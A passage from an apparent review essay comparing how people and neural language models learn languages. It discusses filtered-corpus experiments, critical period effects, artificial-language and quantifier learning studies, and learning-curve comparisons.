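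Average PMI in the corpus was 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for demonstratives, a ranking that would produce the human-like order. But PMI did not predict the models' choices for individual phrases. The order it favoured matched the models' choice in only 52% to 54% of cases, and, if anything, larger PMI differences went with slightly weaker preferences.

### Did the models have other clues?

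Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld looked for direct evidence that their filter might have missed. They found no phrases like "those two were very fast", which would show that demonstratives precede numerals. This is surprising in 100 million tokens of English, and the parser may have labelled such phrases in a way the search did not cover. They found modifiers after nouns, including 65,773 numerals (as in "step 5") and 29,725 adjectives, but no demonstratives. This pattern could teach a model to keep demonstratives on the left, but it would help with both demonstrative pairs, and one of those pairs was the weakest.

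Articles may be a more important clue, because the filter did not count "the" as a modifier and so left phrases like "the two dogs" and "the fluffy dogs" in the corpus. Since "these" appears in many of the same positions as "the", a model could have learned where "the" goes and treated "these" the same way. The filter also treated a series of adjectives as one modifier. Parsers often label "many" as an adjective, so phrases like "many fluffy dogs" may have stayed in and shown that quantity words come before descriptive ones. Retraining without these phrases would show how much they contributed.

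The human experiment also tested something that the model experiment did not.

| | Culbertson and Adger | Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | Adults who spoke English | Networks with random starting weights |
| Position of modifiers | After the noun | Before the noun, with some exceptions |
| Earlier experience of several modifiers | Yes, in English | None |
| Order that follows meaning | "mugs green these" | "these green mugs" |
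| Order it competed with | "mugs these green" | "green these mugs" |
| Strongest preference | Demonstrative with adjective | Demonstrative with numeral |

English word order and meaning favoured different answers in the human experiment, but in the model experiment a simple rule that demonstratives come first would produce the same answer as a rule based on meaning. The models generalised beyond the phrases they had seen, but the result does not show which rule they used. An experiment closer to the human one would train a model on ordinary English, then on phrases like "mugs green" and "mugs these", and then test it on phrases with both an adjective and a demonstrative.

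Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld also don't report results for models trained on the unfiltered corpus, so we can't tell whether 70% to 76% is close to what those models would score on these phrases or far below it.

### Learning what not to say

Learners also have to work out which sentences are unacceptable, usually without anyone telling them. English speakers reject "one hour was lasted by the meeting" but accept "the editor was defenestrated by the writer", though they have probably never heard either verb in the passive. Under the entrenchment hypothesis, they rely on how often they hear a verb in other constructions. A learner who hears "last" many times, but never in the passive, concludes that it has no passive, but hears "defenestrate" too rarely to conclude the same about it.

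To test whether frequency explains which passives models accept, Leong and Linzen removed passives of ordinary verbs from the training data until they were as rare, relative to active sentences, as the passives of verbs like "last". For "drop", they cut 1,146 passives to 18 and kept 3,253 active sentences. They repeated this for 12 pairs of verbs, with five models for each. In every case, the altered verb's passive became less acceptable to the models, while other verbs did not change significantly. But it usually remained much more acceptable than the passives of verbs like "last", so frequency was only part of the explanation.

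Leaks have the opposite effect here to their effect in studies of missing constructions. Leong and Linzen used a simple text search to collect 500 likely passives and found that their filter had missed 24 of them. At that rate, it would have missed nearly 60 passives of "drop", about three times as many as they meant to keep. This would have weakened the intervention, so frequency may matter more than the experiment suggests.

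Leong and Linzen avoided this problem in another experiment by adding a made-up verb to the corpus in up to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. Models trained on more of these active sentences accepted the verb less in the passive. The same experiment tested whether verbs are easier to use in the passive when the action strongly affects someone or something, as "rob" does and "hear" does not. Leong and Linzen count the result as support for this idea, but the effect was small and in the opposite direction. The models disfavoured the passive more when the made-up verb had appeared in sentences like those with "rob".

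### A second language, early or late

People who start learning a language after childhood usually learn it less well than those who start early, but they keep their first language better. Adults who emigrate seldom forget their first language entirely. By contrast, a 2003 study found that adults whom French families had adopted from Korea as children no longer recognised Korean, though some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. Researchers call these critical period effects. One explanation is that the brain becomes less plastic as it matures. Another is that learning a language itself makes the connections involved harder to alter.

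In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues tested whether learning alone is enough to produce critical period effects. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a masked model, on pairs of languages, usually making six passes through 600 million tokens of each language. In the main experiment, the first language was German or Finnish and the second was English.

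| Schedule | What the model received | Comparable person |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | English throughout | Speaker of one language |
| Interleaved | Both languages from the start | Bilingual from birth |
| Sequential | First language, then only English | Emigrant who loses contact with the first language |
| Sequential-interleaved | First language, then both | Late learner who keeps using the first language |
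| Sequential with a penalty | As sequential, but with changes to the weights restricted | Late learner with a less plastic brain |

The sequential models, which met English late, learned it slightly better than the interleaved models, which met it from the start. A critical period would have had the opposite effect. Extending training to 48 passes per language, which delayed English much further for the sequential models, made the two groups about equal.

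This comparison favours the sequential models, because they could use all their weights for English while the interleaved models had to maintain two languages. To test how well the first language survived, the researchers reversed the order and made English the first language. The sequential models rapidly lost nearly all their English once they moved on to German or Finnish, while models whose training continued to include English kept it. The sequential models resembled adopted children in losing their first language, however long they had trained on it.

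Constantinescu and colleagues could produce something like the adult pattern only by adding a penalty called Elastic Weight Consolidation. In its usual form, it changes the quantity that training minimises to

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L₂ is the model's error on the second language, θᵢ is one of its weights, and θᵢ* is the value of that weight at the end of first-language training. *F*ᵢ estimates how important the weight was for the first language, so changing important weights incurs a larger penalty. A higher λ makes the whole network less plastic.

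With the penalty, the models kept much of their first language and learned the second less well. A very high penalty strength (λ) preserved the first language almost completely but prevented the models from learning much of the second, while a low λ did the reverse. The researchers chose the value at which the models were about equally good at both languages. The results show that a loss of plasticity could produce both human effects together, but the researchers had to decide when the penalty began and how strong it was. The penalty also began all at once, whereas the human brain matures over years.

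These results are evidence against the claim that any successful learner will develop a critical period simply by learning, but much weaker evidence that the human critical period is innate. Earlier experiments with very small networks did find that early learning made later learning harder. Today's models may avoid this because they have so much spare capacity.

The training procedure may also have kept the models plastic. Training usually adjusts the weights by smaller and smaller amounts, but Constantinescu and colleagues followed common practice and reset their size when the second language began. Training sequential models without the reset would show whether they still learn the second language as easily and forget the first as completely.

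## Do people and networks agree when they learn the same artificial language?

Researchers have no human data to check results like those from filtered corpora against, but they can compare networks with people on small artificial languages, which people can learn too. So far, people and networks have usually learned the same kinds of language more easily. The size of the difference in difficulty has matched less well, and people and networks often make different mistakes.

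### Ten languages of varying regularity

Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024), in *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?*, tested two kinds of model on ten languages from an earlier human experiment. Groups of adults had developed the languages while playing a communication game. Each language has labels for 23 short scenes in which one of four unfamiliar shapes moves in some direction. In an irregular language, the labels for one shape moving in two directions might be "kuim" and "goom". In a regular language, they might be "fest-ii" and "fest-ui", where "fest" refers to the shape and the ending to the direction.

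To measure regularity, the researchers compared every pair of scenes in two ways:

meaning difference = (1 if the shapes differ, 0 if not) + |angle₁ − angle₂| / 180

form difference = number of letters that must change / length of the label

Turning "kuim" into "goom" changes three of the four letters, so the difference between these labels is 0.75. The labels "fest-ii" and "fest-ui" differ in one of seven characters, counting the hyphen, or about 0.14. A language's structure score is the correlation between the differences in its labels and the differences in the scenes they describe, so it is high if similar scenes have similar labels. The ten scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.85.

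In the human experiment, 100 adults learned one language each. They saw scenes with their labels, picked the scene that matched a label, and produced labels, with feedback. Galke and colleagues trained 1,000 LSTMs on the same three tasks for 100 rounds, using 100 random seeds per language. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a prompt containing all 23 scenes and labels, followed by one scene without a label. The LSTMs started from random weights, while the adults already knew at least one language and GPT-3.5 had already been trained on human language.

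After learning more regular languages, all three kinds of learner generalised more systematically to 13 new scenes and produced more similar labels for them. Each row of this table shows their labels for one new scene.

| Regularity of the language | Person | LSTM | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | woti | kite | hihi |
| Middle | fuottoa | fuotio | fuottu-u-u |
| High | nif-k | nif-kks | nif-k |

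Some of this agreement comes from the languages themselves. A new scene has one obvious label in a regular language but many possible labels in an irregular one, and people who learned the irregular languages disagreed with each other too.

The trend in generalisation is also weaker evidence than it looks that people and networks learn in the same way. A learner that labelled each new scene by copying the label of the most similar scene it knew would appear to generalise more systematically from regular languages without having learned any rule, because its new labels would inherit whatever regularity the language had. Comparing people and networks with this simple learner would show how much of the trend needs another explanation.

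Training 1,000 networks gives precise results for these ten languages, but there are still only ten languages to compare on regularity, and they differ in other ways too. For example, one moderately regular language marks diagonal movement but does not distinguish between the diagonals. Networks often did better on such languages early in training, probably because there was less to learn.

### Different rates of error

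People gave a wrong label 33.3% of the time on the 23 scenes they had studied, compared with 13.9% for LSTMs and 7.4% for GPT-3.5. These rates depend heavily on the test conditions. GPT-3.5 had the correct label in its prompt and only needed to copy it. The LSTMs were tested after 100 rounds of training and would have made more errors earlier.

In all three groups, wrong labels were closer to the correct ones when the language was regular. Someone who has learned the parts of a regular label may confuse two directions but still get the shape right. The slope of this relationship differed between people and LSTMs. Galke and colleagues attribute the difference to the LSTMs memorising labels easily after enough training.

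Another difference is that people watched videos of the scenes, whereas each LSTM received six numbers, four identifying the shape and two giving the direction. Galke and colleagues wanted to give each learner the format it could process most easily. But people had to discover that shape and direction mattered, a part of the task the networks didn't have to do because their input already separated the two.

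Earlier work had suggested that networks, unlike people, gain nothing from regularity. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) reviews studies in which networks invented codes to describe objects to each other and generalised well whether or not the codes were regular. Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith later traced the missing link between regularity and generalisation to the measure of regularity, which underestimated regularity when a code had several forms for one meaning. Galke and colleagues based their structure score on the same measure. An apparent difference between people and networks can therefore come from how researchers score a language.

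### Learning a made-up quantifier

Quantifiers allow a more detailed comparison because researchers have taught several of the same meanings to both people and networks. Simple quantifiers like "some" and "every" are generally monotone, conservative and quantitative. Every sentence in the table has the form "*Q* triangles are red".

| Property | Definition | Has the property | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
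| Monotone | Adding red things never makes a true sentence false, or removing them never does | at least 3 | an even number of |
| Quantitative | Only the numbers of things matter, not their order or identity | at least 3 | the first 3 |
| Conservative | Only the triangles matter | not all | not only |

"Not only triangles are red" is true if something other than a triangle is red, so checking the triangles is not enough.

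Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019), in *Learnability and semantic universals*, tested all three properties with small LSTMs, which learned two quantifiers at a time. A network received up to 20 objects, one after another, and then judged whether the sentence was true. For a sentence about red triangles, the input for each object would be:

| Object | Input |
|---|---|
| Red triangle | 1 0 0 0 |
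| Triangle of another colour | 0 1 0 0 |
| Red object of another shape | 0 0 1 0 |
| Any other object | 0 0 0 1 |

The network also received numbers indicating which quantifier to judge. The researchers compared how soon the networks became reliably accurate on each quantifier, using a *t* statistic, which is the average difference divided by its standard error.

| Comparison | Which the networks learned sooner | Size of *t* |
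|---|---|---|
| at least 4, or at least 6 or at most 2 | at least 4 | 9.4 |
| at most 3, or at least 6 or at most 2 | at most 3 | 15.3 |
| at least 3, or the first 3 | at least 3 | 7.5 |
| at least 3, or the last 3 | at least 3 | 26.5 |
| not all, or not only | No reliable difference | 1.1 |
| most, or "there are more *A*s than *B*s" | No reliable difference | 0.8 |

The second experiment is closer to a repetition of the first than to separate evidence about quantifiers like "at most 3". "At most 3" is true exactly when "at least 4" is false, and the training data contained equal numbers of true and false cases. A network learning either quantifier alone would therefore face the same problem with the true and false answers swapped.

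Such pairs may not represent all possible quantifiers. In their 2026 survey, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe a larger study by Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025), who used a grammar to generate a very wide range of quantifiers and gave each a degree of monotonicity between 0 and 1. The degree depends on how much one learns about a quantifier from the closest monotone one. For "between 3 and 5", the closest is "at least 3", which gives the right answer except when there are more than five. "An even number of" has a degree of only about 0.001. Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld then trained a network on each quantifier for a fixed time and measured the area under its error curve. Networks tended to learn more monotone quantifiers more easily.

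Monotone quantifiers also tend to have shorter definitions in a logical notation, so simplicity might explain their advantage. But in a follow-up analysis, ease of learning predicted the degree of monotonicity better than definition length did, and it still improved the prediction when the analysis included both. This makes the result for networks much more general. The largest human experiment covers only eight meanings, too few to show whether the same relationship holds for people.

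### The same test with people

*Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals* (Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik, 2026) reports an online experiment in which each of 372 English speakers learned one meaning for the word "gleeb". They saw a row of up to eight shapes under a sentence such as "Gleeb of the squares are red" and judged whether the sentence was true. They received feedback on 84 training trials but not on the final 12 trials.

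| Meaning of "gleeb" | Average accuracy on the final trials | People with at least 10 of 12 correct |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | 81% | 51% |
| at most 2 | 67% | 30% |
| between 3 and 6 | 67% | 22% |
| an even number | 58% | 22% |
| the first 3 | 70% | 24% |
| the last 3 | 70% | 23% |
| not all | 67% | 43% |
| not only | 53% | 4% |

People did significantly better on "at least 3" than on either non-monotone meaning or either meaning that depends on order. The networks had shown preferences in the same direction. But people also did significantly better on "at least 3" than on "at most 2", although the two are exact opposites and anyone who knows one could answer correctly for the other by reversing each answer. "At most 2" did not differ significantly from the non-monotone meanings, so the human advantage was for "at least 3" and not for monotone quantifiers in general.

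People had difficulty with "at most 2" partly because they often failed to accept it when no shapes had the right colour. Accuracy on such displays was only 50% for "at most 2" and "an even number", which are both true of zero. But these mistakes cannot explain the whole gap. If two of the 12 test items had no shapes of the right colour, leaving them out would raise accuracy on "at most 2" from 67% to about 70%, still well below 81%.

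"At least 3" is the easier expression in every significant comparison for the first two properties, so anything else that makes it easy would make both properties look important. It may be easy because it is familiar. In the corpus that Ramotowska and colleagues searched, it occurs about 19 times per million words, while "between 3 and 6" and "an even number of" each occur about 0.2 times. But "the first 3" is more common, at 71 times per million, so familiarity cannot explain why people found it harder than "at least 3".

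Another possibility is that people matched "gleeb" to an English word they already knew. When the researchers asked what it meant, common wrong answers included "most", "some" and "half". Someone who thought it meant "some" would score about 8 out of 12 if the true meaning was "at least 3", because they would be right about all six true items and the false items with no shapes of the right colour. If the true meaning was "an even number", they would score about 5.

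Ramotowska and colleagues found that meanings with the three properties mostly kept their overall advantage when they controlled for whether people had identified the meaning, guessed another quantifier, or given no quantifier, though the advantage for the quantitative property was no longer significant. They see this as evidence that the advantage does not come from matching "gleeb" to English words. However, people who wrongly guessed "some" would produce the same advantage, so the control does not rule out that explanation. The number of people with at least 10 correct answers is better evidence, because the guess "some" would rarely score so high. On that measure, "at least 3" still had more than twice the success rate of the non-monotone and order-dependent meanings.

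### Why did only people prefer the conservative meaning?

The clearest disagreement is over "not all" and "not only". Networks learned them equally quickly, but 43% of people learned "not all" and hardly anyone learned "not only". Two of the 46 people who tried "not only" got at least 10 answers right. Someone who guessed on every trial would have about a 1.9% chance (79/4,096) of scoring that high, so if all 46 people had guessed, two or more would have done so about one time in five. The researchers conclude that people can learn this meaning, but two successes are weak evidence.

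The networks' result follows from how Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik encoded the objects. "Not all triangles are red" is true if the input `0 1 0 0` occurs anywhere in the sequence, and "Not only triangles are red" is true if `0 0 1 0` does. Swapping the second and third numbers turns one task into the other. Both kinds of object were equally common, and the random starting weights did not favour either position, so the average learning times had to be the same. The researchers expected this result and presented the experiment as a check on their method.

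The other comparison is similar. "Most *A*s are *B*s" means that there are more *A*s that are *B*s than *A*s that are not. "There are more *A*s than *B*s" also compares two kinds of object, because the objects that are both *A* and *B* count equally on each side:

|*A*| > |*B*| if and only if |*A* but not *B*| > |*B* but not *A*|

Neither experiment could show whether networks would show the same preference as people if they had to treat the noun differently from the rest of the sentence. A fairer test would give the network the words of the sentence and each object's shape and colour, so that it had to use "triangles" to decide which objects were relevant.

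Human results have also depended on the wording of the sentence. In 2013, Tim Hunter and Jeffrey Lidz found that children learned "not all" more easily than "not only", but they tested only ten children on each. Spenader and De Villiers repeated the study with adults in *Are conservative quantifiers easier to learn?* and found no such advantage. Their three further experiments, which were also small, found none either. An earlier experiment by Ramotowska, which left out "of the", also found no difference. The 2026 experiment and a 2022 study by Tyler Knowlton and colleagues both used "gleeb of the" and found a clear advantage for conservative meanings.

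"Of the" makes it almost certain that "gleeb" is a determiner, a word like "some" or "most" that goes with a noun. One reason this could matter is that English speakers say "some of the triangles" but never "only of the triangles" or "not only of the triangles". They may therefore not have considered "not only" as a meaning for "gleeb", even though the phrase is very common. In that case, the advantage would come from their knowledge of English.

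The second explanation is that the way people build the meaning of a sentence prevents any determiner from being non-conservative. As Spenader and de Villiers explain it, a determiner with a non-conservative definition would produce sentences that were always true, always false, or equivalent to sentences with an ordinary quantifier. Knowlton and colleagues propose a related account, in which people treat the noun as naming a group and then check its members one by one. In both accounts, "not only" would be hard to learn as a determiner even if the idea itself is simple.

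The evidence about the sentence frame comes mostly from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Randomly assigning people to sentences with and without "of the" would be a better test. To help separate the explanations, researchers could then train a network on ordinary English and teach it "gleeb" in both kinds of sentence. If the meaning "not only" became harder to learn only when the sentence contained "gleeb of the", exposure to English would be enough to produce the human pattern.

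### Human experiments in a prompt

Researchers can also give an artificial language to a large model in its prompt, as Galke and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) adapted three published human experiments for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so the results may not hold for newer models.

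The first experiment, by Kathryn Schuler and colleagues, taught nine made-up nouns. Regular nouns formed their plural with "-ka", and each exception had its own ending. One version had five regular nouns and four exceptions. The other had three regular nouns and six exceptions, but the regular nouns were the most frequent, so "-ka" still appeared on most plurals. The table shows how often each learner used "-ka" on new nouns.

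| | Five regular, four exceptions | Three regular, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals with "-ka" in training | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Adults and o3-mini used "-ka" about as often as they had encountered it. Children seem to have treated it as a rule only when most of the nouns followed it. Like the children, GPT-4o used "-ka" much less in the second version, but it used the ending less than they did in both versions. A model can therefore resemble one group of people and not another, though neither of these models was designed to resemble adults or children.

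Virginia Valian and Seana Coulson's 1988 experiment used sentences of two phrases, each with a marker followed by a content word, and certain markers went with certain content words. People made fewer errors as the test went on, especially when the language had few markers and each occurred often. Neither model improved during the test or did better with frequent markers.

GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors than people overall, and Ma and Xu count it as similar to people when the markers were less frequent. But it made different errors. People noticed almost every mistake in word order but had trouble matching markers to content words. GPT-4o never accepted an incorrect sentence but rejected about 40% of the correct ones. If half the sentences are correct, it would score 80%, the same as a person who accepted all the correct sentences and 40% of the incorrect ones. The other model, o3-mini,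 rejected nearly everything. When asked afterwards how it had decided, it often described comparing each sentence with the examples in its prompt.

The third experiment tested both models on strings of letters from two grammars, one simpler than the other. A correct string such as "X X V J" had an incorrect partner with one letter changed, "X X T J". Both models improved with feedback and did better on the simpler grammar, as people had in Andrea Alamia and colleagues' 2020 study. However, the models judged only 120 strings, compared with 480 for people.

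Ma and Xu ran each model 15 times in the first and third experiments to match or exceed the number of human participants. In the noun experiment, these runs used only three orders of the training text, five times each. They also set GPT-4o to choose the most probable output at every step, so repeated runs with the same prompt would vary little. Fifteen such runs are therefore much less informative than 15 people.

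### The return of prior language

Prior language is a problem again with pretrained models. If GPT-4o treats a new plural ending as people do, it may have learned this from human-written text. Galke and Raviv argue that training on human data can explain most of the similarities researchers have found between people and large language models.

The model may also have learned about the experiment, if its training text included the original paper. Ma and Xu used the original study's made-up nouns, such as "mawg" and "tomber", and told the models that they would see an artificial language, followed by a test. New nouns would reduce the risk of recognition, but would not remove what the model has learned about languages and experiments in general.

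For some purposes, a pretrained model is a better match for adult participants than a network with random weights, because the adults also already know a language. A network with random weights cannot show how that knowledge affects what they learn next. Agreement between adults and GPT-4o could help predict how adults will behave in a new experiment. It is much weaker evidence about whether their preferences come from general learning biases, because both could have acquired the same preference from English.

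Learning from a prompt also differs from training. The model's weights do not change, and the model can refer back to every example while it answers, so GPT-3.5 could copy a label that a person had to remember. To compare a pretrained model's memory with people's, researchers could fine-tune the model on the examples and leave them out of the test prompt.

### Direction, strength and errors

The best-supported agreement between people and networks is in the direction of their preferences. Both generalised more systematically from regular labels. Both also learned "at least 3" more easily than meanings that depend on order, and the networks learned "at least 4" more easily than a non-monotone quantifier. Since the networks started with random weights, these preferences do not require previous experience of a language.

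Evidence on relative strength is much weaker. Three of the quantifier comparisons used exactly the same meanings with people and networks. For people, the table shows the odds of a correct answer for the first meaning divided by the odds for the second.

| Comparison | Networks: size of *t* | People: ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3, or the first 3 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| at least 3, or the last 3 | 26.5 | 1.9 |
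| not all, or not only | 1.1, not significant | 2.2 |

The two measures have different scales, but they should rank the comparisons similarly if the preferences have the same relative strength. All three effects were about the same size in people, but in networks the effect was very large for "the last 3", smaller for "the first 3" and absent for "not only". "The last 3" may have been hard for the networks because they received the objects one at a time, with no indication of which would be last, whereas people saw the whole row. In an earlier experiment, people also found "the last 3" harder than "the first 3" at the start of training, so they may share some of this difficulty. Similarly, people and models both preferred the human-like order of modifiers, but their preferences were strongest for different pairs.

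People's and networks' errors have been similar only in a general way. Both made smaller mistakes in regular languages, but people had particular trouble with displays containing no shapes of the right colour, and GPT-4o rejected correct sentences that people accepted. Average accuracy does not show such differences. A more exact comparison would correlate people's and networks' error rates across test items. Because people do not match each other perfectly, the same correlation between two halves of the human participants would show how much agreement to expect.

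## Can a model's learning curve be compared with a person's?

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, gave people and language models the same facts to learn and compared their progress. The facts were about how five famous people ranked in invented chess skill, for example Lincoln first, Einstein second and Roosevelt third. Learners judged statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein", and then saw the right answer. Each repetition covered eight statements. The final test added statements that learners had to work out, such as "Einstein is worse at chess than Lincoln" or "Lincoln is better at chess than Roosevelt".

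The researchers gave 72 people 20 repetitions and fine-tuned three open models, each with about 70 billion weights, for 75 repetitions. They also tested the models without fine-tuning by adding each statement and its answer to the prompt.

| Learner | Repetitions needed to pass 90% accuracy | Accuracy on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 10 | 86–90% |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 73–79% |
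| Models shown the facts in their prompt | No more than 2 | Between the other two |

The fine-tuned models recalled every statement they were trained on but performed at chance when the names came in the opposite order. More repetitions could not have fixed this by improving recall, which was already perfect.

The difference in speed is less informative, and Han and McClelland state it only for their own training settings. They used a method called LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights *W* alone and learns a correction to them:

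*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

In standard LoRA, every number in *B* starts at zero, and *A* cannot improve until *B* has changed. The factor α/*r* was 1/128, which made the correction even smaller. Han and McClelland tried several values of α and *r*, but report only one initial learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each adjustment. Other choices could have raised or lowered the 35.

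The human figure also depends on which participants are counted. Han and McClelland excluded 18 people whose accuracy was below 80% over the last four repetitions. The other 54 averaged about 97%. If the 18 averaged less than 70%, the average for all 72 was below about 90% at the end of training.

The fine-tuning curve also had a long flat start, which the human curve lacked. Networks with several layers often learn this way, and LoRA's starting point may have prolonged the flat period. But averaging people's learning curves can hide flat starts in the individual curves. If each person improved suddenly, but at a different time, the average would rise smoothly. Runs that start from the same pretrained model would tend to improve at about the same time, so their average would stay flat at first.

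Han and McClelland consider a comparison like theirs easy to make with fine-tuning but impossible with pretraining. Most experiments on altered languages train a model from scratch on millions of words, a task nobody can give a person.

### Steps, words and years

Experimenters usually plot a model's progress against training steps or passes through the text, and a person's against trials, hours or age. In *Mission*, each training step covered 330,000 to 400,000 words, or about 12 days of listening at the 30,000 words a day that Ziv and colleagues assume for a child. GPT-2 needed about 500 steps before its curves clearly separated. That is equivalent to 15 to 18 years of listening, and children know most of their language's grammar long before that age.

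The rate for converting words of training data into years of a child's experience is uncertain. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, so hearing 100 million words would take between 8 and 83 years.

Training on the same text repeatedly makes the conversion harder. A model that reads 100 million words 12 times has had 1.2 billion word exposures, or about 110 years' worth at 30,000 words a day, but has seen only about nine years' worth of different text. Which number to use depends on the purpose, because the amount of different text limits what the model could learn, while the number of exposures affects how well it can memorise that text. After the first pass, the curve partly reflects rereading, which has no close equivalent in a child's experience.

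One solution is to train a separate model on each amount of text and plot the finished models' scores as a curve. But the training settings may suit some amounts better than others. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) gave every model 20 passes over its text, so models with more text also had more training steps. When they tried other settings on small corpora, longer training and stronger measures against overfitting usually worked better. The curve therefore reflects both the amount of text and the training settings.

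These problems can undermine claims about how much experience a learner needs. They matter less when researchers compare two languages by training models on corpora of the same length for the same number of passes.

### The choice of learning rate

A simple learner shows what the learning rate can change. Suppose its error after *t* examples is

error = (1 − η*s*)ᵗ

where η is the learning rate and *s* is how much the learner can take from each example in a given language. The table shows how many examples it needs to bring the error down to 10%.

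| Learning rate | Easier language (*s* = 1) | Harder language (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 22 |

Doubling the learning rate halves the time a network takes to learn each language, but the easier language still takes about half as long as the harder one. Researchers choose a learning rate that makes the network train well, so its absolute learning speed is weak evidence about people. The ranking of the two languages may still be informative.

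Real networks are less predictable. Too high a learning rate can stop a network from learning at all, and the tokeniser, the warm-up and the order of the text may change which language it learns more easily. Researchers therefore have to check that the ranking of languages stays the same when these factors change.

### Memory, meaning and the test

Transformers' near-perfect memory of the preceding text could affect how languages rank in difficulty, as well as how fast the models learn them. A language that is hard for people because they have to remember a word across a long clause may be easy for a Transformer.

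Text also leaves out much of what children learn from. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) points out that models learn only by predicting the next token, and that they are trained with "teacher forcing". Under teacher forcing, the model always receives the correct earlier words, whatever it predicted. By contrast, a child who says something unclear may get a puzzled look or the wrong toy. Without objects or conversation partners, a model may learn words and constructions in a different order than a child does, and the languages it learns easily may also differ.

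The measurements differ too. A model's training curve usually shows how well it predicts text, while a person's shows how often they answer correctly or whether they use a word. Suppose a model is given two verb forms, and the relative probability it assigns to the correct one rises from 0.30 to 0.49. Its accuracy on that item stays at zero, but a further rise to 0.51 takes the accuracy to one. Gradual learning can therefore look sudden, depending on the measure. Han and McClelland avoided this problem by giving people and models the same true-or-false questions.

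### Which person?

A pretrained model is a reasonable comparison for adults, who already speak a language and, in Han and McClelland's experiment, already knew who Einstein was. A model trained from random weights is closer to a child learning a first language, although the child's brain matures during those years while the model's design stays the same.

A language model's surprisal may help predict how adults read but add little to predictions of when children first say words. Portillo López (2026), in *From Exposure to Expectation*, compared three language models' surprisal at 225 Spanish nouns with the ages at which children begin to say them. A noun's length and how often adults used it when speaking to children together explained 37.5% of the variation in age. Adding surprisal explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. But surprisal from one of the same models helped predict how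 long 45 adults looked at words while reading, even when the model was given only the previous three words.

Portillo López used fully trained models that had learned mostly from text for adults, so the study does not test whether a model's learning curve matches a person's. It shows that a model's success in matching adult readers is not evidence that it learns as children do.

Averages also hide differences within each group. In Han and McClelland's experiment, people who said they had kept the whole ranking in mind scored about 10 percentage points higher on the test than those who had relied on it less. Children also hear different speech. Feng and Frank trained models on 100,000 words recorded around each of 16 children, and every model predicted new speech recorded around its own child better than speech recorded around other children. The average advantage was 0.77 bits per word, which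 makes perplexity about 1.7 times as high for the other children's recordings. About 95% of the advantage came from words absent from the model's training text, so it mainly reflects vocabulary. The models' scores on grammar tests differed little from child to child.

### What different claims require

A researcher can make several claims about how a model resembles people, and some are much harder to establish than others. The table starts with the hardest.

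| Claim | What has to match | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same absolute speed | Performance after the same amount of experience | Nothing that affects speed |
| Same curve shape | The curves, once one has been stretched by a constant factor | Overall speed |
| Same order of acquisition | Which words or rules come first within a language | Speed and shape |
| Same ordering of languages by difficulty | Which of two languages is easier to learn | Speed, shape and the order within each language |

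The order in which a model learns parts of one language is harder to interpret than a comparison between two versions of that language. If a model learns questions before relative clauses, the reason may be that questions are more common in the text or that the test of questions was easier. Those explanations are less likely if it learns prepositions before postpositions in otherwise identical corpora with equivalent tests. Experiments on altered languages usually need only this second kind of comparison.

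Comparing a model's learning curve with a person's requires that the same features make a language hard for both. Differences between people and models in memory or meaning can therefore undermine even the least demanding claim based on the comparison.

### Speed and shape

No one has shown that models trained from scratch learn at a human speed. Bowers and Mitchell argue that models need many orders of magnitude more language than children because models lack human innate biases. Adjusting the learning rate cannot fully answer this argument, because even with an ideal rate, a model might still learn less than a child from the limited amount of distinct speech a child hears. But a child also has surroundings, conversation and a developing memory, so the gap does not show that models need more language because they lack innate knowledge of grammar.

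For the shape of the curve, Frank compared word learning in models with parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's statistical model, a child's chance of saying a word depends on the child's ability and the word's difficulty:

log [P/(1 − P)] = ability − difficulty

ability = constant + κ log(age)

In the model, a κ of 1 means that a child gains the same amount from each new piece of experience, and a higher κ means that later experience counts for more. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ = 10.6, a child who has a 50% chance of saying a word at 20 months has a 73% chance at 22 months, compared with 52% if κ were 1.

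Frank also trained GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children and fitted a curve to each word's surprisal. The equivalent of κ stayed near 1, meaning that learning did not accelerate. Separate models trained on different amounts of text showed no acceleration either, so repeated passes over the text alone don't explain the result.

A high κ alone does not prove that children's learning accelerates. Suppose a child starts to say a word after hearing it 100 times, and hears it at random moments but at a steady average rate. The chance that the child has heard it 100 times is about 2% when the expected number of hearings is 80, and about 97% when it is 120, so the curve is steep even though every hearing counts equally.

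This example does not explain Frank's other piece of evidence. Within each class of words, such as nouns or verbs, children need far fewer exposures to the words they learn later. A child may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but later repeat "ibex" after a single trip to the zoo. Better memory, faster processing and knowledge of other words could all contribute. Frank acknowledges that the parents' reports also reflect how well children can speak. The exact difference in κ is therefore uncertain, but the evidence is against treating a standard model's curve as a slower version of a child's.

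### Order of acquisition

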